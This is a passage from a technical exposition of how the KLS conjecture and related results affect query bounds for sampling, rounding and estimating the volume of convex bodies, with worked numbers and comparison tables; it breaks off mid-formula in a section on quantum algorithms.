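Since | |X| − √n | is at most | |X|² − n | / √n, this implies that the average of (|X| − √n)² is at most C. Most of the probability therefore lies in a shell of radius √n whose thickness does not grow with n, which is where the name comes from. In the isotropic cube the variance of |X|² is 0.8n, so in 1,000 dimensions the length of a random point is about 31.6, with a standard deviation of 0.45. In a million dimensions the length is about 1,000 and the standard deviation is still 0.45.

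Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec proved the thin-shell theorem in 2025, before anyone had proved the KLS conjecture. Yuansi Chen and Klartag then found the best constant in the theorem. As Bizeul and colleagues recount, Var(|X|²) ≤ 8n, with equality when the coordinates are independent exponential variables shifted to have mean zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's bound C_P ≤ 25 gives only the weaker bound 100n.

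### Why a Poincaré bound at each stage is not enough

The thin-shell theorem applies to isotropic distributions, but the intermediate stages of cooling are generally not isotropic. Applying the KLS theorem at each stage gives C_P ≤ C · ‖Cov(μ_s)‖, and hence a variance of at most order n · ‖Cov(μ_s)‖. This would be enough if the largest variance in any direction stayed bounded along the path. Kook and Vempala had conjectured that it does, but their later paper *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) disproved the conjecture with an example of Pierre Bizeul's in which the largest variance grows to order n^(1/3).

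The worst possible growth is n^(2/5), according to *Optimal Covariance Inflation under Gaussian Tilts* (Gao, Ji and Liu, 2026). The paper's example shows how a factor that pulls points towards the origin can widen a distribution. It is a body with one special axis. Far out along that axis, the cross-sections contain only points whose other coordinates have an unusually small sum of squares. These points make up a tiny part of the body's volume, so the uniform distribution is narrow along the axis. The Gaussian factor favours these points. It makes the other coordinates of a random point slightly smaller, so the point can lie far out along the axis.

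With growth of n^(2/5), the Poincaré argument gives V of order n^(7/5) and a cooling complexity of n^2.7. So even with the full KLS theorem at every stage, this argument would improve the 2025 exponent only from 2.75 to 2.7.

Kook and Vempala's September proof bounds the variance of |X|² without bounding the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Let Q be the least number such that Var(⟨MZ, Z⟩) ≤ Q · tr(M²) for every isotropic log-concave Z and symmetric matrix M. If the body is symmetric about the origin, the mean stays at zero and the variance of |X|² is at most Q times the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. That sum is n for the uniform distribution. One eigenvalue of size n^(2/5) adds only n^(4/5) to it, so a few eigenvalues this large have little effect on the bound, but the proof has to rule out many of them occurring at once.

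The eigenvalues sum to the average of |X|², which can only fall as s increases from zero, so the eigenvalues that grow gain no more in total than the others lose. Kook and Vempala bound the total loss by Q · n · s, using the definition of Q to control how fast the eigenvalues change. The curvature of the Gaussian factor also keeps every eigenvalue below 1/(2s). Each eigenvalue that has grown therefore adds at most 1/s times its growth to the sum of squares. Together they add at most Q · n, so the sum of squares never exceeds (1 + Q) · n.

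For bodies that are not symmetric, the mean can move as well. Including this effect, they obtain

Var(|X|²) ≤ (2Q² + 6Q) · n

at every stage. They write that Kook got a rough version of the stability proof by prompting GPT 5.5 and 5.6 Pro, and that both authors then checked it, simplified it and wrote the final version.

### What the October proof adds to cooling

The October proof adds very little to cooling. Kook and Vempala used Klartag's 2023 theorem to bound Q by a constant times log n, which put logarithms into their schedule. But Letwin had already shown in July that Q ≤ 8, so the variance is at most 176n in every dimension. The October bound C_P ≤ 25 gives the weaker bound Q ≤ 100, by the same calculation as for |x|². The thin-shell theorem, its stability along the path and the exponent 2.5 all hold without the October proof.

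The October proof does improve step 3, the walk from the last restricted Gaussian to the uniform distribution. This walk takes on the order of n² · C_P iterations, so the proof removes a factor of √(log n) compared with Letwin's bound, or log n compared with Klartag's. But the walk takes only about n² iterations, and the total remains on the order of n^2.5, up to logarithms.

### Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities

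A cold start would cost little more than a warm one if isotropic log-concave distributions satisfied a log-Sobolev inequality with a universal constant. The log-Sobolev constant C_LS is the least number for which

Ent(f²) ≤ 2 C_LS · ∫ |∇f|² dμ

holds for every locally Lipschitz f, where Ent(g) = ∫ g log g dμ − (∫ g dμ) · log(∫ g dμ). It controls the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under ν of log(dν/dμ), where ν is the current distribution. Under heat flow for μ, the KL divergence falls at least as fast as e^(−2t/C_LS), just as the χ²-divergence does with C_P in place of C_LS.

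For the unit ball in the 1,000-dimensional cube, the χ²-divergence starts near 10¹⁴²⁵ and the KL divergence starts at 3,281. Reducing the χ²-divergence to 0.01 takes at most about 1,640 · C_P, while reducing the KL divergence to the same level takes at most about 6.4 · C_LS. If C_LS were bounded, the time would depend on log log M instead of log M.

No such bound holds for all isotropic log-concave distributions. The exponential distribution with density e^(−x), whose Poincaré constant is 4, is a counterexample. Take f(x) = e^(ax/2) with 0 < a < 1. Then

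Ent(f²) / (2 ∫ (f′)² dμ) = (2/a²) · (a/(1 − a) + log(1 − a)).

This is 2.5 at a = 0.5, 16.5 at a = 0.9 and 193 at a = 0.99, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1, so no finite C_LS works. Log-concave distributions can have exponential tails, which a log-Sobolev inequality rules out because it forces the tails to fall off as fast as a Gaussian's. A Poincaré inequality forces only exponential decay.

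On a convex body the tails end at the diameter D, so C_LS is finite. Kook and Vempala's 2025 paper on cold starts contains a short derivation of how large it can be. By the Poincaré inequality, the probability of lying further than r from any set that holds half the probability is at most about exp(−r/√C_P), up to constants. Since r cannot exceed D, this is at most exp(−r²/(D√C_P)), which is a Gaussian tail. For log-concave distributions, a theorem of Emanuel Milman's converts Gaussian tails back into a log-Sobolev inequality, with

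C_LS ≤ C · D · √C_P.

The October proof removes the last logarithm from this bound, leaving C_LS of order D for isotropic bodies, which is the best possible order.

Cutting off the few points far from the origin reduces D to order √n, so C_LS is of order √n. A walk that needs n² · C_LS steps then takes n^2.5 steps. Lee and Vempala proved this bound for the speedy walk from any start and showed that it is tight. But the bound does not count rejected proposals, which can be very numerous from a cold start, so it did not give an algorithm with n^2.5 queries. Gaussian cooling now achieves n^2.5 queries. It benefits from a log-Sobolev inequality at each stage, because a restricted Gaussian has C_LS ≤ σ².

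Kook and Vempala think n^2.5 could conceivably be the best possible complexity from a cold start, given the lower bound for the speedy walk. That bound applies only to the speedy walk, so a different method might do better.

Only the first sample needs the extra queries. Once the algorithm has a nearly uniform point, it can start the next walk there, which takes on the order of n² queries. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, the first sample takes about 32 million queries and each later one about a million. For a hundred samples, the later ones account for about three quarters of the total. Of the two bounds, the October proof improves only the one for later samples, by a logarithmic factor.

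## How much does it cost to make a convex body isotropic?

The bounds of n² queries from a warm start and n^2.5 from a cold start apply to bodies that are already nearly isotropic. Usually the user knows only that the body K contains a ball of radius r and lies inside a ball of radius R. The user then has to round K first, which means finding an invertible matrix T and a point z for which T(K − z) is nearly isotropic. In *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) require the variance to be between ½ and 2 in every direction and the mean to be within ½ of the origin. Each query about the rounded body is a query about K at the corresponding point, so a walk can run in the new coordinates without extra queries.

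Liu and colleagues proved that about n³ queries are enough to make any convex body isotropic, and that no algorithm can do much better. If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, that is a billion queries in 1,000 dimensions, the same number needed to draw a thousand samples after rounding.

### Samples are expensive until the shape is known

If we knew the mean m and the covariance matrix A, we could take z = m and T = A^(−1/2). An algorithm has to estimate both from random points of K. It needs at least n points, because a smaller sample has no variance in some directions, and a constant multiple of n is enough. But generating each point takes many queries while K is badly proportioned. If K contains a unit ball, the ball walk takes on the order of n²κ queries per point from a warm start, where κ is the largest variance in any direction.

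If K is the isotropic cube in 1,000 dimensions, stretched by a factor of 40 along one unknown axis, then κ is 1,600, and one sample takes 1.6 billion queries instead of a million. Estimating the covariance from 1,000 samples takes 1.6 trillion. This box is well-rounded, since its mean squared distance from the centre is 2,599, or about 2.6n. In a well-rounded body κ can be of order n, so the direct method needs n samples at n³ queries each, or n⁴ in total, as Vempala, Jia and colleagues noted in *Reducing Isotropy to KLS* (2021). Lovász and Vempala's 2003 rounding algorithm also takes on the order of n⁴ queries.

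### Starting with a few rough samples

He Jia, Aditi Laddha, Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala found a faster method in *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS*. It first estimates the body's widest directions, which takes only a few samples.

The sample covariance of ten points from the stretched cube has one eigenvalue near 1,600, from the long axis. Its other nonzero eigenvalues are noise. They are near 100 because the sample spreads the narrow directions' total variance of 999 over only about ten directions. The long axis stands out clearly, but the sample contains almost no information about the other 999 axes.

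The algorithm now doubles every direction whose estimated variance is below a threshold of n. The long axis stays as it is, and the box now contains a ball of radius 2. Measured in units of that radius, κ has fallen from 1,600 to 400, so each sample costs a quarter as much. The narrow directions now have four times the variance, so the algorithm needs four times as many samples to keep the noise at the same level. It repeats this until the known ball has a radius of about √n, and then takes on the order of n samples to estimate the whole covariance matrix. For the box, without constants and logarithms, the stages are:

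| Radius r of the known ball | Samples (about r²) | Queries per sample | Queries in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 400 million | 1.6 billion |
| 4 | 16 | 100 million | 1.6 billion |
| 8 | 64 | 25 million | 1.6 billion |
| 16 | 256 | 6.3 million | 1.6 billion |
| 32 | 1,000 | 1.6 million | 1.6 billion |

The total is about 10 billion queries, compared with 1.6 trillion for the direct method. These figures only illustrate how the query counts balance. With the constants in the 2020 version, the doubling loop would not start below about 4,500 dimensions, and the algorithm would go straight to the full-size sample.

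Stretching the narrow directions by 40 at once would work for this box, but not for a body that also has a direction with standard deviation 5. Ten samples are too few to detect that direction's variance of 25, so the algorithm would stretch it too, to a standard deviation of 200. If the algorithm only doubles, the direction's variance passes the threshold after three stages, when the sample is large enough to reveal it.

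In a general body, the known ball does not quite double. After the stretch, K contains a ball of radius 2r within the doubled directions. In the other directions the standard deviation is at least about √n, so K extends at least that far. By convexity, K then contains a full ball of radius

2r / √(1 + 4r²/n).

For r = 4 and n = 1,000 this is 7.76 instead of 8. The loss is small as long as r is well below √n, which is why the loop stops there.

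### Where the KLS constant enters

At a stage where K contains a ball of radius r and has covariance matrix A, a sample from a warm start takes on the order of n² · C_P/r² queries. The general form of the KLS bound gives C_P ≤ C · ψ_n² · ‖A‖. The stretching keeps ‖A‖ at about n, up to a logarithm, because the algorithm never doubles a direction whose estimated variance is already above n. With r² samples, the stage costs

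r² · n² · (ψ_n² · n)/r² = n³ψ_n².

The radius cancels, as in the table, and there are only about log n stages. Gaussian cooling supplies the first point in n³ queries. Making a well-rounded body isotropic therefore takes Õ(n³ψ_n²) queries.

### From well-rounded bodies to all bodies

For a general K, the algorithm intersects K with a small ball around the known centre, rounds the intersection, enlarges the ball and repeats until the ball covers K. The complexity depends on how much the ball can grow at each step while the next intersection stays well-rounded in the current coordinates.

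The 2020 version of *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* intersected a convex body K with a ball and doubled the ball's radius at each step, which would give Õ(n³ψ_n²) queries for every convex body. It relied on a lemma that if the intersection of K with a ball is nearly isotropic, then the intersection with a ball of twice the radius is well-rounded. But the change of coordinates that makes the intersection isotropic usually turns the ball into an ellipsoid, which the lemma does not cover. According to Liu and colleagues, the version published in 2026 leaves the statement for ellipsoids as a conjecture and increases the radius by a factor of only 1 + 1/√n at each step. This multiplies the volume of the intersection by at most e^√n, whereas doubling the radius can multiply it by 2ⁿ.

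In 1,000 dimensions, doubling the radius takes about 22 of these steps. In general, there are about √n phases of n³ψ_n² queries each, or n^3.5 · ψ_n² queries in total. With Lee and Vempala's 2016 bound on ψ_n, the total is n⁴, no better than the 2003 algorithm. The polylogarithmic bound of 2022 reduced it to n^3.5.

### How an ellipsoid can hide a long direction

Liu and colleagues disproved the conjecture by using intersections of cubes and balls to construct a symmetric convex body K and an ellipsoid E for which K ∩ E is isotropic, but the variances of K ∩ 2E add up to at least a constant times n². A well-rounded body would have a total of order n.

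Their theorem also covers smaller enlargements. If E grows by a factor of e^λ, with λ between 1/n and a certain constant, the variance in one direction can grow by a factor of order (nλ)². So λ must be at most of order 1/√n to keep this variance below order n. The step size of 1 + 1/√n was therefore already the largest, up to a constant factor, that a method needing a well-rounded body at every phase could use. A faster algorithm had to work with less round bodies, for which the ball walk is too slow.

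### A particle that keeps its direction

The new algorithm's sampler is faster than the ball walk. If K contains a unit ball and its largest variance is κ ≥ 1, the sampler takes Õ(n²√κ) queries on average from an M-warm start with constant M, while the ball walk takes n²κ. For the stretched cube, the bound per sample falls from 1.6 billion queries to 40 million. For an isotropic body, the two bounds are the same.

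The sampler simulates a process called reflected kinetic dynamics. A particle moves in a straight line and reflects off the boundary of K like a billiard ball. At random times, it takes a small Gaussian step and draws a new velocity.

The difference is easiest to see on an interval of length 100. A random walker with steps of length 1 needs on the order of 10,000 steps to cross it. A particle moving at speed 1 crosses in time 100. The particle must change its velocity occasionally, or it would bounce back and forth at the same speed forever and its position would stay predictable. But if it drew a new velocity after every unit of time, it would again need time of about 10,000 to cross. The best choice is about one new velocity per crossing.

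The Poincaré constant C_P of this interval is 100²/π², or about 1,000. The random walker's time is proportional to C_P and the particle's to √C_P. Andreas Eberle and Francis Lörler proved that reflected kinetic processes approach their limiting distribution on a time scale, called the relaxation time, of order √C_P. The analysis of the new sampler uses this result where the analysis of the ball walk uses the conductance bound, and C_P again comes from the KLS bound.

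A rough count shows where the factor n² can come from. If K contains a unit ball, its surface area is at most n times its volume. A particle whose velocity has variance one in each direction therefore hits the boundary at most about 0.4n times per unit of time on average (0.23n in the isotropic cube). Reflecting the particle requires the boundary's orientation at that point, and finding this from yes-or-no answers takes on the order of n queries. The algorithm therefore uses about n² queries per unit of time, and the particle must travel for a time of order √κ.

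### Halving the Gaussian factor

Liu and colleagues replace the growing ball with the restricted Gaussians of Gaussian cooling, which have density proportional to exp(−t|x|²/2) on K. They start with a large t, then alternately round the distribution and halve t until t is small compared with 1/R². For a body with R = 1,000r in 1,000 dimensions, about 56 halvings bring t down to 1/R², and a few more make it small enough to stop. The older method would need about 220 enlargements of the ball, and this number grows with √n.

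After t is halved, the new distribution may be far from round in the old coordinates. Points with probability as small as about e^(−n) under the old distribution can become typical. A log-concave distribution can have exponential tails, so such points may lie about n standard deviations from the mean. If k coordinates are independent and exponential, the probability that all of them exceed d is e^(−kd), which is at least e^(−n) only if d ≤ n/k. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding general bound, that the new distribution's k-th largest standard deviation in the old coordinates is at most of order n/k, up to logarithmic factors. In 1,000 dimensions, one direction may therefore have a standard deviation of about 1,000, but only about ten directions can have one as large as 100.

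The total variance can then be of order n², but the standard deviations add up to only about n log n. Each phase uses the stretching method of Jia and colleagues with the threshold raised from n to n². When the known ball has radius ρ, a sample takes about n² · n/ρ queries, and about ρ samples are enough. Each stage therefore costs

ρ · n² · (n/ρ) = n³.

In 1,000 dimensions, the algorithm begins by drawing a few samples, each of which takes a billion queries. When ρ is 32, it draws about 32 samples that take 31 million queries each, and at the end it draws about 1,000 samples that take a million each. With the ball walk, the first sample alone could take n⁴ queries, or a trillion.

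t changes so much between phases that points from one phase are not a warm start for the next. The algorithm therefore keeps only the coordinates and uses a separate cooling run, in small steps, to produce a new starting point for each batch of samples. Each run takes at most about n³ queries. The number of phases is logarithmic in n and R/r, so the algorithm uses Õ(n³) queries in total, and it succeeds with probability at least 5/6. The same bound holds for log-concave distributions if the algorithm can evaluate V.

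According to the paper's statement on AI use, in April 2026 the authors had a bound of n^3.25 for symmetric bodies and n^3.5 in general. In July, they obtained n^3.25 for all bodies and the lower bound described below by prompting GPT 5.6 Sol directly. The final algorithm came in mid-September, when they asked GPT 6 Astra to improve the manuscript. This algorithm skipped most of the steps in their earlier versions, and the model did not find it again when they repeated the experiment. They found the counterexample to the ellipsoid conjecture by hand.

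### Why rounding cannot take much less than n³

Liu and colleagues prove that every randomised algorithm that rounds each convex body with probability at least 2/3 needs on the order of n³/log² n queries for some bodies, even if R/r is only polynomial in n.

The proof hides a direction in a random body. Take about n¹⁰⁰ half-spaces of the form

⟨Z_i + Ξ, x⟩ ≤ 1,

and let K be their intersection. The Z_i are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and Ξ is a much smaller Gaussian vector that is the same for all of them. With high probability, K has nearly the same standard deviation s in every direction, but its centre of gravity is about 4s from the origin, in the direction opposite to Ξ. A successful rounding has to find the centre to within about 0.7s, and anyone who knows the centre that precisely also knows the direction of Ξ to within 60 degrees.

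The probability that a random direction in n dimensions is within 60 degrees of a fixed one is exponentially small in n. In 1,000 dimensions, it is about 10⁻⁶⁴. An algorithm that finds the fixed direction this accurately must therefore gain information of order n.

Each query gives very little information about Ξ. Even if the oracle also identified the first half-space that a query point violates, the answer would only concern the sum Z_i + Ξ. The coordinates of Z_i have standard deviation 1, while those of Ξ have a standard deviation of order √(log n)/n. Observing a signal of variance τ² through noise of variance 1 gives information of order τ², which is log n/n² here. The large number of possible answers adds another factor of log n. Each query therefore gives at most a constant times log² n/n², so gaining information of order n takes at least order n³/log² n queries.

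Sampling comes close to this limit. The average of k independent random points from K is about √(n/k) standard deviations from the centre, so getting within 0.7 standard deviations takes about 2n points. At n² queries per point, the total is again of order n³.

The lower bound comes entirely from the difficulty of finding the centre. The hidden-direction bodies have nearly equal variances in all directions from the start, so the argument does not exclude a faster way to learn the scales alone. The bound also describes only how the number of queries grows with n, and it is weak in practical dimensions. With the constants in the proof, it would exclude only algorithms that make a handful of queries when n = 1,000.

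### How much the cubic bound owes to the conjecture

The paper by Liu and colleagues is dated 6 October 2026, two days after the complete proofs of the conjecture appeared, and does not use them. It uses Klartag's 2023 bound, C_P ≤ C · log n · ‖A‖, instead. The sampler's time is of order √C_P, so using the proved conjecture shortens it by a factor of √(log n). Several other logarithmic factors remain, including the number of phases.

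Earlier progress on the conjecture mattered more. Because the new sampler depends on the square root of C_P, the complexity of rounding with it is n³ψ_n, compared with n^3.5 · ψ_n² for the older method for general bodies. The table shows the complexity of each method under successive bounds on ψ_n, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method | With ψ_n | 1995 bound | 2016 bound | 2022 bound or later |
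|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovász and Vempala, any body | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ |
| Jia and colleagues, well-rounded bodies | n³ψ_n² | n⁴ | n^3.5 | n³ |
| Jia and colleagues, any body | n^3.5 · ψ_n² | n^4.5 | n⁴ | n^3.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, any body | n³ψ_n | n^3.5 | n^3.25 | n³ |

For general bodies, the drop from n^3.5 to n³ in 2026 came from the new sampler and the halving schedule. Even with the 1995 bound on ψ_n, they would have given n^3.5, which the older method reached only with the 2022 bound.

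## What does the proof change for computing volume?

The proof removes a logarithmic factor only from the rounding part of the query bounds for volume. If a body is well-rounded, about n³/ε² queries are enough to estimate its volume with relative error ε, and this bound never depended on ψ_n. The rounding algorithm of October 2026 extends the bound to all convex bodies.

### Why a volume algorithm needs randomness

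A simple way to estimate the volume of K is to find one ellipsoid inside it and another that contains it. Vempala and colleagues cite Fritz John's theorem that if E is the largest ellipsoid inside K, then K lies inside a copy of E enlarged n times about its centre. But the larger ellipsoid has nⁿ times the volume of the smaller one, a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 100 dimensions.

No deterministic algorithm with polynomially many queries can do much better. *Volume Estimates and Rapid Mixing* (Bollobás, 1997) explains György Elekes's argument. Suppose the oracle answers every query as if K were the unit ball. After m queries, K could be either the ball or the convex hull of the queried points that lie in the ball, because both bodies give the same answers. For each of these points v, take the ball that has the segment from the origin to v as a diameter. If x is outside all these balls, then ⟨x, v⟩ <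 |x|² for every v, so a half-space contains the hull but not x. The small balls therefore cover the hull. Each has a radius of at most ½, so the hull has at most m/2ⁿ of the unit ball's volume.

In 100 dimensions, the answers to a million queries can be consistent with two bodies whose volumes differ by a factor of more than 10²⁴. (Adding the 200 points at distance 1 along the axes ensures that the hull contains a ball of radius 0.1, and hardly changes this factor.) Any number the algorithm returns is wrong by a factor of at least 10¹² for one of the two bodies. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi strengthened the result by proving that, for any algorithm that makes nᵃ queries, there is a body for which the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the volume differ by a factor of at least (cn/(a log n))ⁿ, where c is a universal constant.

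The hull depends on the queries, which are predictable if the algorithm is deterministic. A randomised algorithm makes different queries on each run, so this construction no longer works. But Rademacher and Vempala note in *Dispersion of Mass and the Complexity of Randomized Geometric Algorithms* that a randomised algorithm still needs exponentially many queries if it fixes them all before seeing any answers. A random walk chooses each query based on the earlier answers.

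### A volume as a product of ratios

If we can sample from K, we can compare its volume with that of the unit ball inside it by counting how many random points land in the ball. In 100 dimensions this is hopeless even for the cube around the ball, where the fraction is about two in 10⁷⁰. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan therefore used a chain of bodies K₀, K₁, …, K_m, where K_i is the part of K within distance 2^(i/n) of the origin. K₀ is the unit ball, K_m is K, and

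vol(K) = vol(K₀) · (vol(K₁)/vol(K₀)) · … · (vol(K_m)/vol(K_(m−1))).

Each ratio is at most 2, so at least half the random points from K_i land in the previous body.

As a small example, suppose K is the cube [−1,1]³ and the balls have radius 1, 1.2 and 1.4. The errors in the table are relative standard errors for 10,000 independent points from each body.

| Body | Volume | Ratio to previous | Points in previous | Error of ratio |
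|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | 4.189 | – | – | – |
| Cube within radius 1.2 | 6.384 | 1.524 | 65.6% | 0.72% |
| Cube within radius 1.4 | 7.674 | 1.202 | 83.2% | 0.45% |
| Whole cube | 8 | 1.043 | 95.9% | 0.21% |

The algorithm is given only the first volume and estimates the three ratios by counting points. A ratio r estimated from N points has a relative error of about √((r − 1)/N). Independent errors partly cancel, so we combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(0.72² + 0.45² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.88%. The estimate of the volume is therefore typically within 0.07 of 8.

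With m ratios of at most 2, the total relative error is at most about √(m/N), so N = m/ε² points per ratio are enough for an error of ε. For the cube [−1,1]¹⁰⁰ there are 333 ratios, and an error of 1% takes about 1.1 billion points in total. The direct comparison with the ball would take about 5 × 10⁷³ points. In general, m is of order n, so the method uses about n²/ε² points. In 1997, Kannan and colleagues could generate each point with about n³ queries, for a total of about n⁵/ε² queries.

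### Using smoother steps

In 2003, Lovász and Vempala reduced the number of points by replacing the chain of bodies with a chain of densities on K. The idea is easiest to see with the restricted Gaussians that Cousins and Vempala used later. Let F(σ²) be the integral of exp(−|x|²/(2σ²)) over K. If σ² = 1/(4n), nearly all of the Gaussian lies in the unit ball, so F is very close to (2πσ²)^(n/2). As σ² tends to infinity, F tends to vol(K).

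To go from variance σ² to (1 + α)σ², draw X from the narrower restricted Gaussian and compute the ratio of the two functions at that point,

Y = exp(|X|²/(2σ²) − |X|²/(2(1 + α)σ²)).

The average of Y is exactly F((1 + α)σ²)/F(σ²), because the density of X cancels the denominator. If K is so large that we can ignore its boundary, the average of Y² divided by the squared average of Y is

(1 − α²)^(−n/2).

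In 100 dimensions with α = 0.1, the integral grows by a factor of 117 in one step, but the relative variance of Y is only 0.65. Estimating the same ratio by counting would give a relative variance of 116. Averaging Y works better because |X|² is nearly the same for most points.

With steps of about 1 + 1/√n, Lovász and Vempala needed about √n ratios and √n/ε² points for each ratio, or n/ε² points in total. Each point takes n³ queries, so the total is n⁴/ε² queries.

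Cousins and Vempala reached n³/ε² queries for well-rounded bodies by taking smaller steps. Halving α doubles the number of ratios but divides the relative variance of each by about four. With α = 1/n in 100 dimensions, doubling σ² takes 70 ratios, and their relative variances add up to only 0.35. So each ratio needs only about 1/ε² points. Once σ² exceeds 1, each point takes more queries, but α can grow to order σ²/n, as in Gaussian cooling from a cold start. The two effects cancel, so each doubling of σ² takes about n³/ε² queries, up to logarithms. When σ² reaches order n, the restricted Gaussian is close enough to uniform that one last ratio gives the volume.

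### Why the cubic bound did not need the conjecture

*A Cubic Algorithm for Computing Gaussian Volume* points out that proving the KLS conjecture would not be enough to give an n³ algorithm. The conjecture had seemed promising because it would reduce the number of queries per point in an isotropic body from n³ to n², and Lovász and Vempala's n⁴ algorithm needed only about n points. But the faster sampling holds only for nearly isotropic distributions, and their algorithm makes the body isotropic only once, at the start. Its later distributions satisfy a weaker roundness condition, which does not guarantee faster sampling. Making every distribution isotropic again would take many more points.

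Cousins and Vempala directly proved the bottleneck bound they needed. An inequality of Herm Brascamp and Elliott Lieb implies that multiplying a Gaussian of variance σ² by any log-concave function cannot increase its variance in any direction. Cousins and Vempala used the localization lemma to reduce the problem to needles, on which the variance is again at most σ². A one-dimensional inequality then gives a Cheeger constant of order at least 1/σ. The algorithm never runs a walk whose target is the uniform distribution, so ψ_n does not appear in the bound.

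### The exponents since 1989

The table below leaves out logarithms. Its second-to-last column shows only the power of n at n = 100, ignoring constants and ε. Between the results in the first two rows, according to Kannan and colleagues, David Applegate, Dyer, Frieze, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits lowered the exponent to 16, 10, 8 and then 7 from 1990 to 1993.

| Result | Queries | Main idea | At n = 100 | Factor the proof removes |
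|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 1989 | n²³ | Random walks and a chain of bodies | 10⁴⁶ | None |
| Kannan and colleagues, 1997 | n⁵/ε² | Isotropic position; separate treatment of corners | 10¹⁰ | None |
| Lovász and Vempala, 2003 | n⁴/ε² | Chain of densities, so fewer points | 10⁸ | None |
| Cousins and Vempala, 2014, well-rounded bodies | n³/ε² | Gaussians that widen faster as they grow | 10⁶ | None |
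| *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS*, any body | n^3.5 · ψ_n² + n³/ε² | Rounding from a few rough samples | 10⁷ | log n, from the first term |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026, any body | n³ψ_n + n³/ε² | Faster sampler for rounding | 10⁶ | √(log n), from the first term |

The last column compares the bound from the final proof with Klartag's 2023 bound. At n = 100, the factors are 4.6 and 2.1. Compared with Letwin's July bound, the factors are only 2.1 and 1.5. The last row simplifies to n³/ε² in Õ notation, as it did without the final proof.

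The two algorithms for general bodies first round K with a matrix T. They then estimate the volume of the rounded body and divide the estimate by |det T|, which leaves the relative error unchanged. Rounding only has to get the variances right within a constant factor, however small ε is, so ε does not appear in the first term.

The last improvement therefore matters most for rough estimates. The older rounding term, n^3.5, exceeds the estimation term, n³/ε², only if the error ε is larger than n^(−1/4), which is 32% in 100 dimensions and 10% in 10,000. For an error of 10% in 100 dimensions, the older algorithm uses about 10⁷ queries for rounding and 10⁸ for estimation, ignoring constants. ψ_n affects only the number of rounding queries, so the final proof can save at most about 9% of the total in this case.

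The table does not predict running times. Cousins and Vempala's stated algorithm takes 10¹⁶ · max(σ², 1) · n² · log(1/ν) steps per point, with ν = (ε/n)¹⁶. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10²² steps per point, whereas n² alone is 10,000. At a billion queries per second, each point would take about 350,000 years, and the algorithm uses more than 200,000 points per ratio. These constants make the proof simple and are a poor guide to how many steps the walk actually needs.

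### What lower bounds allow

Rademacher and Vempala proved that estimating volume to within a certain constant factor requires on the order of n²/log n queries, even for randomised algorithms. The bodies they used to prove this are parallelepipeds, the sets where |⟨A_i, x⟩| ≤ 1 for each row A_i of an n-by-n matrix A. Such a body has volume 2ⁿ/|det A|, so estimating its volume is equivalent to estimating |det A|.

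To make the problem easier for the algorithm, suppose the oracle also identifies the first row that a rejected point violates. Each query then has n + 1 possible answers, and each answer restricts the rows separately. After q queries, there are at most (n + 1)^q possible sequences of answers. Rademacher and Vempala show that if there are at most 2^(n² − 2) sequences, then for at least half of the possible matrices, by volume, the answers leave the determinant uncertain by more than a constant factor. In 100 dimensions, exceeding that number of sequences takes about 1,500 queries.

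Vempala (2026), in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies*, obtains nearly the same bound, n²/log² n, from a pair of parallelepipeds. Both have the same long direction, but one is three times as long in that direction and has three times the volume. An algorithm that estimates volume to within a factor of two can therefore tell them apart, and to do so it must find a point in the longer body but not the shorter one. With high probability, all such points lie close to the long direction, which is perpendicular to n − 1 random rows that the algorithm does not know. The same construction gives a lower bound of n²/log² n for drawing one nearly uniform point, up from the previous bound of order n.

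These lower bounds are about a factor of n below the n³ upper bound. Parallelepipeds cannot close this gap because, as Rademacher and Vempala note, about n² log n queries are enough to find the whole matrix A to good accuracy, and the volume can then be computed without further queries. A stronger lower bound would need bodies that take more queries to learn.

The algorithm uses about n³ queries because it needs about n points and each takes about n² queries. As σ² doubles from 1 to 2, the logarithm of F grows by a quarter of the typical value of |X|². Since |X|² varies by about √n from point to point, averaging it to within ε takes about n/ε² points. The recent n^2.5 bound for a cold start does not lower the total, because it applies only to the queries needed to get the first point. An algorithm with fewer than n³ queries would have to compute the volume from fewer points or use fewer queries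 per point.

The n³ lower bound for rounding does not rule out computing volume with fewer queries, because an algorithm can estimate a volume without rounding the body. The bodies that Liu and colleagues use for that bound are already well-rounded. Each contains a ball of radius 1/(3√n) around the origin and lies in a ball whose radius is about √(0.2n/log n) times as large. Cousins and Vempala's algorithm can therefore start on them without a rounding step. The difficulty in rounding these bodies is finding the centre of gravity, which the algorithm does not need to know.

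### Integrating other log-concave functions

The volume of K is the integral of the function that equals one on K and zero elsewhere. The same method can integrate exp(−V) for any convex V, if the algorithm can evaluate V at any point. One way to see this is to add a coordinate t and integrate exp(−t) over the region where t ≥ V(x). This region is convex because V is, and the result equals the integral of exp(−V).

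Cousins and Vempala's algorithm estimates the probability that a standard Gaussian point lands in a convex set containing the unit ball. It takes about n³/ε² queries and needs no rounding, however long the set is. The algorithm can stop once the variance σ² reaches 1, so each sample point takes at most about n² queries.

For general log-concave functions, Kook and Vempala obtained a bound of n^3.5 + n³/ε² in 2025, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation*. Liu and colleagues' rounding algorithm also works for log-concave distributions, so it should reduce the first term to n³, but they state this improvement only for volumes of convex bodies.

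### Quantum algorithms

With a quantum computer that can query the oracle in superposition, ψ_n affects the whole bound. Zhang's algorithm uses about

n^2.5 · ψ_n + n^1.5 · ψ_n/ε

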